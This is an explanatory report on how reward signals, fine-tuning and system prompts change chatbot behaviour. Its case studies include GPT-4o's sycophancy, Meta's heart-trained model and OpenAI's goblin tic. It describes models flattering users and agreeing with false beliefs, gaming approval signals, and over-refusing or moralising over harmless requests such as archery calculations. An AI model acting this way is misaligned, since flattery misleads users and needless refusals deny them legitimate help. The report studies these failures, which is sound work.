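The example assumes that thumbs-up ratings favour flattery, and there is decent evidence that people's ratings often do. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 participants. Validating advice left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they rated the validating assistants higher on preference and trust.

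Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a preference makes a model more sycophantic. They define sycophancy narrowly, as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Under the ideal formula, training increases sycophancy if the starting model's agreeing replies have a higher average value of exp(R / β) than its correcting replies. When the penalty is strong, this reduces to comparing average rewards. When it is weak, a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can make training increase sycophancy even if correcting replies have a higher average reward.

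They then measured how often public reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. For each prompt containing a mistake, they generated 64 replies that went along with it and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. They also drew several replies from a model and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more replies, the one they kept agreed with the mistake more often on those prompts and less often on the rest.

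Preference training doesn't have to make a model sycophantic, since the reward was higher for correction on most of the prompts. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to mark agreement as correct. They didn't test this, but a chatbot's thumbs-up ratings do come from the person who wrote the prompt.

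The formula assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation. Real training has neither, so the formula is better for predicting the direction in which a model will change than the amount.

### Heart reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that is close to the business-plan example. It used the heart emoji that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's replies, though only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on this signal: 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

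Han and colleagues assigned real users to the three versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each version:

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The most visible change was in tone. Replies became "more positive and bubbly", with more exclamation marks, though their length barely changed. The model also asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart to close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, and the model trained on hearts learned to say goodbye. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight said goodbye again and again.

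Users were randomly assigned and the training was otherwise identical, so the weight on hearts is the most likely cause. The formula fits the setup only loosely, since Han and colleagues gave each signal its own set of prompts. Approval rose by a small absolute amount, from about 0.1 to 0.128 percent of replies, but the change in manner was plain to the researchers when they read the replies.

The version that said "bye" most often also scored highest on hearts in the live test. A company that trains a model on approval and then uses approval to decide what to release will have trouble noticing this kind of problem.

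### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The company expected users to find the change fairly subtle and didn't make much of an announcement. The new version was markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

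By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The programmer Simon Willison found that post "relatively thin" and much preferred the longer account that followed on 2 May.

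According to the longer account, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, since user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

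This closely resembles the business-plan example, where two changes that are tolerable separately add up to a lot of flattery. The resemblance makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but it isn't evidence that it is right. OpenAI called the explanation an early assessment and hedged most of the causal claims. It didn't publish the signal weights or identify the primary signal. It also didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs data, the obvious way to find out how much that signal contributed.

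The two posts also leave the role of the thumbs data a little unclear. The first says OpenAI generally uses thumbs ratings to teach its models, while the second describes them as an additional signal introduced with this update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way. Willison was surprised that they seemed to be a new reward signal, since OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years.

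The rollback is good evidence that something in the update was responsible, but it doesn't show whether the cause was the thumbs signal, the fresher data or another change, because OpenAI reversed all the changes together. The success of the system-prompt patch doesn't show that the old prompt caused the problem, because an instruction not to flatter can also suppress flattery that comes from training. The patch also made the cause harder for outsiders to identify, since anyone who compared Saturday's replies with Wednesday's saw the combined effect of a new prompt and an old model.

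Memory is a partial suspect. OpenAI saw cases in which users' stored memories made sycophancy worse but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Good test results and a bad feeling

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. The small number of users who tried the model in a live A/B test also seemed to like it.

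Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked its testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No evaluation in the release process specifically tracked sycophancy either. OpenAI chose to rely on the quantitative results despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

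The good A/B result is less reassuring because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just added the same kind of rating to the rewards. A model that had learned to win thumbs-up ratings would be expected to do well. Meta's heart experiment had the same weakness, except that Han and colleagues also read the replies and counted the goodbyes in them.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to explain its updates better, including subtle ones.

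### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a more detailed investigation than the company's account of flattery in GPT-4o, even though the problem was less serious. Uses of the word "goblin" are easy to count, while measuring flattery requires someone to decide which praise is deserved.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company began investigating the model's verbal tics, which Wu and colleagues define as recurring expressions that have little to do with what the reply needs to communicate. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

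A 175 percent rise means the habit became 2.75 times as common, but it could still have been rare, since OpenAI gives no absolute rates. OpenAI wasn't very worried at the time. The timing suggested the new model was the cause but didn't rule out other explanations, such as a change in what users were asking about, and OpenAI says the habit may have begun earlier.

With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common still, and this time OpenAI found that goblin mentions were concentrated in replies using Nerdy, one of several personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy's system prompt instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy reply therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin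 mentions as any other reply ((66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5)).

OpenAI took this concentration as evidence against a general internet trend, which should have spread mentions of goblins more evenly. That seems right, but the concentration also fits at least two other explanations. The playful prompt alone might have produced the goblins, or people who pick a personality called Nerdy might talk about fantasy games more often.

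OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare replies the model produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that didn't. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the replies with those words higher, and did so in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited.

Because the replies answered the same tasks, users' interest in fantasy can't explain the difference in scores. The 76.2 percent is the share of datasets in which the creature replies scored higher, not the share of goblin replies that earned a bonus, and it doesn't measure the size of the bonus. The signal also may not have favoured goblins as such. If playful replies earned high scores and happened to contain more goblins, the word would have become more common as a side effect, much as "bye" did at Meta.

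### How the goblins got out of the Nerdy setting

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without the prompt, so the company tracked these mentions during training in both conditions. As goblin mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

"Relative" matters here. Suppose goblins went from 1 percent to 4 percent of Nerdy replies and from 0.01 to 0.04 percent of the others. Both rates quadrupled, though an ordinary user would still hardly ever meet a goblin. (These figures are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish the real ones.)

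The most informative result in the investigation is that goblins also became more common in replies written without the Nerdy prompt. A system prompt can't affect replies written without it, so the Nerdy prompt cannot be the whole explanation, and the change must have reached the weights. The result also shows where the formula for ideal training fails. The formula treats every prompt separately, so a reward that applies only under the Nerdy prompt should not change any other replies. In a real model, the same weights produce every reply, so an update that makes goblins more likely in one setting can make them more likely everywhere.

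Another part of the same training run, rather than the Nerdy reward, could have raised both rates. Repeating the run without that reward would test this, but OpenAI doesn't report having done so.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could have spread the model's habit of mentioning goblins. Training rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded replies contained goblins. The model then wrote more goblins during training, and OpenAI reused some of its output as example replies in the imitation stage, which made the word even more likely to appear. When OpenAI searched the example replies for GPT-5.5, it found many with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

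OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. A drop was to be expected even without any change in the weights. By the company's figures, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds if Nerdy replies had mentioned creatures only as often as all other replies did.

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even with GPT-5.4's Nerdy replies excluded. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause of the habit. The Nerdy prompt can't explain the mentions in a model that never ran with it, which supports the idea that the habit passed through the training data. The comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from example replies in that data and how much from the rewards in GPT-5.5's own training.

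### What outsiders could find out

People outside OpenAI first learned of the problem from the company's attempt to fix it. OpenAI had published its instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, and Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that they banned mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The ban didn't explain why OpenAI needed it.

People quickly proposed theories. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of the people rating replies had loved goblin imagery and that some quirk of training had exaggerated their taste. Another guess was that programmers' slang for mysterious bugs had spread from coding to other subjects. Arena, a service that lets people compare models, published a plot of creature words across GPT models and noted that requests sent through its service included no instruction against goblins.

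*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an attempt to reproduce the habit through the API. Its author asked five GPT models for a creature beginning with G, ten times each with no system prompt. GPT-5.5 said "giraffe" every time. When asked for a favourite word that starts with g and ends with n, it chose "garden" nine times out of ten and never "goblin", whereas GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times. An open question about fantasy and adventure produced two goblin mentions in 50 replies across the five models. The author took the results as evidence against the habit being an artefact of preference training and leaned slightly toward coding personas as the trigger. After OpenAI published its explanation, a commenter noted that Alexander seemed to have been right.

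OpenAI found a reward that favoured creature words, but it doesn't say whether any human rater preferred responses that mentioned goblins.

The experiment was sensible for an hour's work, but it tested the wrong kind of reply. OpenAI had described creatures turning up in metaphors, and a one-word reply has no room for a metaphor. Ten replies are also too few to reliably detect a rare habit. If a model mentions goblins in one reply out of a hundred, ten replies will contain none about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰). One commenter on the post had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour and got goblins every other turn after telling it they liked them.

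With enough conversations, outsiders can establish that a word has become more common, as Arena did. But they can't check the 2.5 and 66.7 percent figures, which come from ChatGPT's private traffic, and they can't see the reward scores or the training data. Wu and colleagues point out that, in general, users' reports cannot isolate a training mechanism inside a company's service. The GPT-4o update is even harder to check, because OpenAI published a diagnosis without the measurements behind it.

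OpenAI says it has since removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and has filtered creature words out of its training data. Outsiders can count how often models trained after those changes mention goblins. If the mentions disappear, that would support OpenAI's account, but because the company made both changes, outsiders couldn't tell from the count alone which one caused it.

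## Warmth and caution trained into the model

Developers deliberately train warmth and caution into a model using example replies and reward signals, the same methods that accidentally gave OpenAI's models a fondness for goblins. Developers can misjudge how much of either trait to train in. A model seems cold if it has too little warmth and seems to lecture if it has too much caution.

### Caution in the weights

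Trained caution is a model's learned tendency to refuse requests, add disclaimers or begin by moralising. Safety training is meant to produce some of this caution. It becomes over-refusal when the model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) gives the example "How do I destroy my inbox before Monday morning?", in which only the verb is alarming. Stronger safety training can make such refusals more common, according to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026). Researchers measure them with XSTest and OR-Bench, two collections of harmless prompts with risky-sounding language.

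Trained caution appears in the wording of the answer itself, which a classifier that outputs a risk score can't write. When a safety classifier intervenes, the user typically sees a stock message, a reply that breaks off or an answer from another model. When a user asked GPT-5.2 Instant, a ChatGPT model from the winter of 2025–26, for help with trajectory calculations for long-distance archery, the model offered to explain the physics but refused to help with "accurately hitting a real target". It then suggested several safer versions of the task, including a simulator for a game.

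Trained caution also appears when the model is used through the API. If the same lecture appears there without ChatGPT's system prompt, the app's hidden context can't be the whole cause. This test is less useful for ruling out classifiers, because providers may run them on API traffic too. The wording of the caveat is a better clue to whether a classifier is involved.

### Five models trained to be warmer

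Companies usually change several things at once, so the best evidence about warmth comes from a controlled experiment, reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in them to sound like the user's closest and most supportive friend, while leaving the facts unchanged. They then trained five finished models a little further on the rewritten replies, a step called fine-tuning. The models were Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion weights), Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

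To check that the training had worked, the researchers used GPT-2, a small older model, to measure how much more probable each reply was after phrases like "My friend said" than after phrases like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

The original and warm models then answered questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent across these tasks. The warm models made more mistakes, and the gap depended on what the user had added to the question:

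| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the claim, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. According to the abstract, warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. The average increase for plain questions was well below that range, so someone who read only the abstract would overestimate the effect on an ordinary query.

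Ibrahim and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning had damaged the models' general abilities. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. In this experiment, training for a warmer tone reduced one kind of competence, but the warm models still refused plainly harmful requests about as often as the originals.

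In the most important comparison, the researchers trained Qwen, the larger Llama and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Error rates for these cold models ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. The cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79 percent of the conditions tested. If fine-tuning on these conversations raised error rates regardless of the replies' tone, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

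The warm and cold training differed in more than warmth. GPT-4o's cold training was unstable, so it needed a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments to the weights) than its warm training. The cold replies were also more concise and direct, and either quality could have helped the cold model. GPT-4o wrote the warm replies under instructions to validate users' feelings. A model trained on thousands of validating replies might learn to validate mistaken beliefs as well, while a different kind of warmth might not have that effect. The title of the earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), was more categorical than the final title, whose "can reduce" fits the evidence better.

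### A reply that blames the training data

A simpler control than cold training is to fine-tune a model on the same conversations without changing their tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, with three models of about 8 billion weights. They rebuilt the dataset at nearly ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites.

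Three of their tests, TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, use the same question sets as the earlier experiment. Averaged over those three, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 points | −6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | −9.0 points | −5.3 points |

Training without any added warmth did about as much damage overall. Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the tests. The training data consisted of long, casual conversations, while most of the tests consist of single questions with definite answers.

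Their result is convincing for small models trained on a lot of mismatched data, but it doesn't overturn the cold comparison, which used larger models and much less data. Ibrahim and colleagues had also found signs that the smallest model was the most fragile. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas the warm models in the first experiment lost accuracy mainly on open-ended questions. Training a large model on warm, cold and untouched versions of the same replies would settle much of the disagreement, but neither team did this.

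The reply provides little evidence about sycophancy because its models were already so sycophantic that they could hardly get worse. Before any training, Llama resisted the user's opinion in only 3.7 percent of test cases.

Shi and colleagues also built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. One version used warm replies throughout. The other varied the tone, with direct replies for mathematics, firm ones when the user was wrong, professional ones for medicine and warm ones for emotional support. With this data, warm training reduced factual accuracy only slightly. But on a test of whether pressure makes a model contradict the answers it otherwise gives, the three warm versions scored 9 to 23 points below the originals, and also below the versions trained with varied tone. The test has only 125 items, so the exact scores are not very reliable, but they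 suggest that uniform warmth does some harm even when the training data suit the task.

### Measuring a trait inside the model

Questionnaires and ratings detect a change in manner only after it appears in replies. Persona vectors offer a way to detect it inside the network. As a model processes text, it represents that text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations when a prompt told it to show a trait with its activations when a prompt told it to suppress the trait. In its simplest form, the calculation is a subtraction:

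v = mean(h | show the trait) − mean(h | suppress the trait)

Here h is the list of activations at a chosen point in the network, and v is the persona vector, a direction that corresponds to the trait. To see whether fine-tuning has pushed a model toward sycophancy, for instance, one can calculate how far its average activations have moved in that direction:

shift = (h̄_after − h̄_before) · v / |v|

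Chen and colleagues found that persona vectors predict the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces, and that adding or subtracting the vectors can control those shifts. A positive shift along a vector means the model has moved toward that trait. A developer could measure shifts along these vectors to get early warning of a problem like GPT-4o's flattery.

The geometry can also describe why training one trait may change another. In an invented example, the vectors for warmth and agreement point in partly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.5 between them. Training that moves the activations 2 units along the warmth vector then also moves them 1 unit along the agreement vector. If the vectors were at right angles, with a cosine of 0, the same training wouldn't move the activations along the agreement vector. A developer would have to measure the actual overlap in each model.

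Later studies suggest that traits overlap, though not uniformly. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) examined applying a persona vector during fine-tuning to keep the model from acquiring an unwanted trait. This only partly suppressed the trait and also affected refusals, so the vectors may be entangled with refusal behaviour. The side effect made the models safer in most cases, but not when Llama was steered against sycophancy. Each result came from a single run.

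*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) steered open models toward pairs of traits and found that the traits in some pairs interfered with each other, while traits that training had already made natural to the model stayed stable. The paper describes personality as a map rather than a set of sliders, but leaves open whether the map still holds after further fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) is more encouraging, because it found persona vectors informative across several stages of training, although it covered only four traits and relied on another language model to judge them.

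Together with the warmth experiments, this work suggests that developers who adjust one trait should expect others to change and should test for those changes. The side effects varied with the model and the training data, so the results don't show that warmth necessarily reduces accuracy. Outsiders can't apply persona vectors to ChatGPT or Claude because the calculation requires access to the model's activations.

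### The distress update of October 2025

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI wanted the model to recognise signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts and unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, to calm the conversation and to point people toward help. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Some wrote ideal replies and others rated the models' answers.

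| Area | Estimated fall in undesired replies in real use | Compliant replies on hard test conversations, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 50% → 97% |

A reply counted as "undesired" if it didn't fully comply with OpenAI's own guidelines. Automated graders produced the test scores. In a separate check, clinicians found that the newer model gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of ratings, so even specialists often differed about what makes a good reply.

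Around the same time, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and began sending some sensitive conversations to different models. The estimated falls in real use may therefore reflect these changes as well as changes to the model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August and 3 October versions on the same tests, which better isolates the model's effect. Scores for mental health and emotional reliance rose on those tests too, which is good evidence that the weights had changed. Accuracy on a test of about 4,000 factual questions fell from 46 to 44 percent, but chance could explain much of that difference.

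None of these figures measures how the update affected people who weren't in distress. OpenAI estimates that 5 in every 10,000 messages (0.05 percent) contain signs of suicidal thoughts, but it didn't publish how often the model misreads other messages as signs of distress. If a model recognised all five but also misread a hypothetical 1 percent of the others, it would respond with concern to about 100 messages from people who were fine, or 20 for every message that warranted it.

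One of the company's sample conversations shows how the update could irritate someone. A user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT thanks them, then says it is there to add to the good things people give them and that they deserve connection with others too. A lonely person might need to hear that, but someone joking after a tedious family dinner probably doesn't, and the model can't always distinguish the two.

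### From GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant

By early 2026 OpenAI was responding to the opposite complaint. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its 3 March announcement of a new default model, the company conceded that GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes refused questions it could safely have answered and could seem overly cautious or preachy. Its tone could also feel "cringe", and it made unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. OpenAI didn't report the number of complaints or the refusal rate. It was promoting a replacement, which gave it a reason to criticize the older model, but companies don't often admit such faults in a model they still offer.

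OpenAI said GPT-5.3 Instant significantly reduced unnecessary refusals and toned down moralising preambles. In its version of the archery conversation, the model asks for the bow's draw weight, the arrow's mass and the distance, and starts calculating.

Another pair of replies is less persuasive. Asked "why can't i find love in san francisco", GPT-5.2 Instant began by telling the user that they weren't broken. Its successor's first sentence also reassures the user that the problem usually isn't "something wrong with them", although OpenAI says the new model skips this sort of reassurance and goes straight to the answer. The new reply later says that the user is about to move to New York, which isn't in the printed question. Either the model had context that wasn't shown, such as a stored memory, or it invented the move. These examples illustrate the change OpenAI intended, but they aren't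 a controlled comparison.

In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the company described its safety approach as "largely the same" as for GPT-5.2 Instant. The two models' scores nevertheless differed:

| Share of replies within OpenAI's safety policies | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.6% | 86.6% |
| Self-harm | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Self-harm, long simulated conversations | 92.0% | 91.1% |
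| Mental health, long simulated conversations | 100% | 98.5% |
| Emotional reliance, long simulated conversations | 95.2% | 99.2% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 83.2% | 92.1% |

OpenAI chose difficult cases for these tests, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The tests also can't detect over-refusal, because a needless refusal counts as a safe reply. The public evidence that GPT-5.3 Instant refuses less is therefore OpenAI's statement and a few examples.

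If OpenAI's statement that its safeguards are unchanged is accurate, the most likely cause is a change in the weights. GPT-5.3 Instant was a new model, some of its safety scores had risen while others had fallen, and the model itself writes the preambles that OpenAI says it toned down. A revised system prompt could also have contributed, and OpenAI didn't publish a comparison that would rule this out. OpenAI could make the chatbot less paternalistic while keeping the same policies and classifiers, by training the model to answer first and leave out the lecture. Unchanged safeguards are therefore weak evidence of how cautious a new model will sound.

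Behaviour can also stay "largely the same" while the balance between the model's training and its external safeguards shifts. The new model did worse on sexual content by itself, and OpenAI relied on separate safeguards in ChatGPT to limit that behaviour. A ChatGPT user might never notice that the weights had become more permissive. The model also scored lower on self-harm, but live tests showed no increase in undesirable replies, and OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy.

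The health results suggest that training can make a model more cautious in one way and less cautious in another. GPT-5.3 Instant did 4 percent better than its predecessor at expressing doubt when a medical question had no certain answer, but 10.1 percent worse on criteria about seeking context before referring someone for care. A user could reasonably call it more careful or less careful, depending on the question.

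### Changes after March 2026

OpenAI trained more caution into ChatGPT again that spring, this time for a narrower set of situations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes training the model to detect risk that builds up over a conversation. A request that looks ordinary by itself may call for care if the user spoke of suicide an hour earlier. OpenAI also added safety summaries, short notes about earlier conversations that are given to the model only when they bear on a serious risk. These notes are hidden context, so the update changed at least two layers, the model's training and the context it receives.

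OpenAI says that safe replies improved by 50 percent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it doesn't give the starting rate. In everyday chats, testers showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries don't make everyday replies noticeably worse, but it doesn't show whether the new training changed the model's tone. An average over everyday chats could also easily hide a few conversations in which a healthy adult got an unwanted warning.

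OpenAI never made GPT-5.4 Instant, so the next model in the line was GPT-5.5 Instant. The *GPT‑5.5 Instant System Card* again describes the safety approach as similar to that of earlier models, with added safeguards because the model was more capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists further updates to the GPT-6 family in October 2026, but their titles give only model names and dates, not whether the models' manner changed. After GPT-5.3 Instant, the May update is the clearest documented change in trained caution, and OpenAI designed it to go unnoticed in ordinary conversation.

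### How much caution is right?

When VentureBeat asked about adult content in GPT-5.3 Instant, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was still working out "how to maximize user freedom while maintaining our high safety bar".

One argument for more caution is the number of users at risk. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025, that would be 750,000 people a week. A bad reply to one of them could contribute to irreversible harm, while an unneeded hotline number usually causes only brief annoyance. OpenAI also faces lawsuits over users in distress, although it has asked people to reserve judgment until the courts establish the facts. Another reason for care is that the warm models in the warmth experiment lost the most accuracy when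 users said they were sad.

This evidence is limited to the replies themselves, and OpenAI published nothing on how users fared after reading them. Replies that clinicians prefer plausibly also help users more, but the October figures don't establish that.

The case against more caution is partly that it can be disrespectful, since adults can ask about archery, medicine or their own sadness without wanting supervision. Needless caution can also withhold useful help. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical questions, the unmodified Llama model's accuracy fell from 43 to 29 percent, and it sometimes pointed the user to crisis support instead of answering. Someone who told such a model they were frightened would get less medical information as a result. However, the other versions in that test changed by only 3 to 6 points, and these were small open models. The public evidence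 of patronising behaviour by large commercial chatbots is mostly complaints and OpenAI's own admission.

Some of the disagreement comes from treating sympathy and agreement as one thing. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, score them separately in conversations where a simulated user keeps pressing the model. In one example, a user believes the Earth is flat and has just been humiliated for it. A good reply keeps to the facts and takes the humiliation seriously. A reply that recites the physics and ignores the person falls into what they call the "paternalism trap", though older sycophancy tests would count that reply as a success. Their scoring rules also penalize a model for overriding decisions that belong to the user.

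Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models. The models gave in to the user under sustained pressure and became cold when instructed to put accuracy first. The instruction changed the models' input but not their weights, so training may not produce the same trade-off.

GPT-5.3 Instant is some evidence that a model can be less cautious without being less safe. OpenAI reports that the model preached less, and it scored better than its predecessor on emotional reliance, where one might expect a less cautious model to do worse. But it scored lower on self-harm, where a mistake could do the most harm. OpenAI could make the trade-off much easier to judge by publishing the rate of needless refusals and caveats in ordinary conversations alongside its safety scores.

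## System prompts, memory and other hidden context

A company that finds its chatbot too cold or too preachy can add a sentence to the system prompt asking for more kindness or fewer lectures, without retraining the model. Every new conversation will then include that sentence. This works because post-training has taught the model to follow instructions, so the same model can sound patient in one app and brisk in another.

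Besides the system prompt, memory and inserted reminders, hidden context can include a personality preset, such as the Nerdy setting that OpenAI retired. Picking a preset from a menu adds a description of that personality to the context. Coding tools also keep the model's earlier reasoning in the context so that the model can build on it. A change to any of these changes the context, c in the formula for a chatbot's replies, but not the model's weights.

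### Instructions about tone

Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026 and published in *System Prompts*, includes the sentence "Claude uses a warm tone." In the same prompt, Anthropic asks for concise replies with brief caveats and advises Claude to say less if a conversation "feels risky or off". A chatbot instructed to be warm could therefore give short answers to a user whose messages look worrying.

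Companies also edit the prompt while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5*, a Spanish-language page of its documentation, has two versions of the model's prompt, from 24 November 2025 and 18 January 2026. The later version adds a passage about criticism that tells Claude to own its mistakes without "excessive apology" and not to become increasingly submissive when a person is abusive. The model's dated ID is the same in both versions. Opus 4.5 may therefore have responded more firmly to abusive users after the January edit, with the same weights, although Anthropic published no measurement of the effect.

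A new model usually arrives with new instructions, so first impressions of it are hard to interpret. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which replaced it in September 2026. Anthropic had added a request for brief, focused replies and a ban on the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". According to an automated summary that Willison set up, it had also dropped rules meant to discourage dependency, such as one against thanking users for reaching out. Users who found Fable 5.1 less effusive could have been noticing the effects of the new prompt, the new weights or both.

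### Fast to change, and only partly public

A company can change a system prompt by editing its text, without a training run, and can undo the change by restoring the old wording. This let OpenAI patch GPT-4o's prompt on a Sunday night, before it had begun restoring the previous model. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* notes that Claude's instructions contain many hotfixes.

Because system prompts can be edited quickly, a company can change a chatbot's manner for everyone with far less testing than it would give a new model. Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt only after an edit went wrong in April 2026.

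Outsiders can see part of this hidden context because some companies publish their prompts. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, began doing so in May 2025. A news article from that month, *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, reported that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major companies checked that had made theirs public. OpenAI later published its instructions for Codex, which is how people learned of its ban on goblins.

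Even Anthropic publishes only some of its system prompts. According to its *System prompts* index page, it publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. Willison points out that Anthropic also doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its tool for office tasks.

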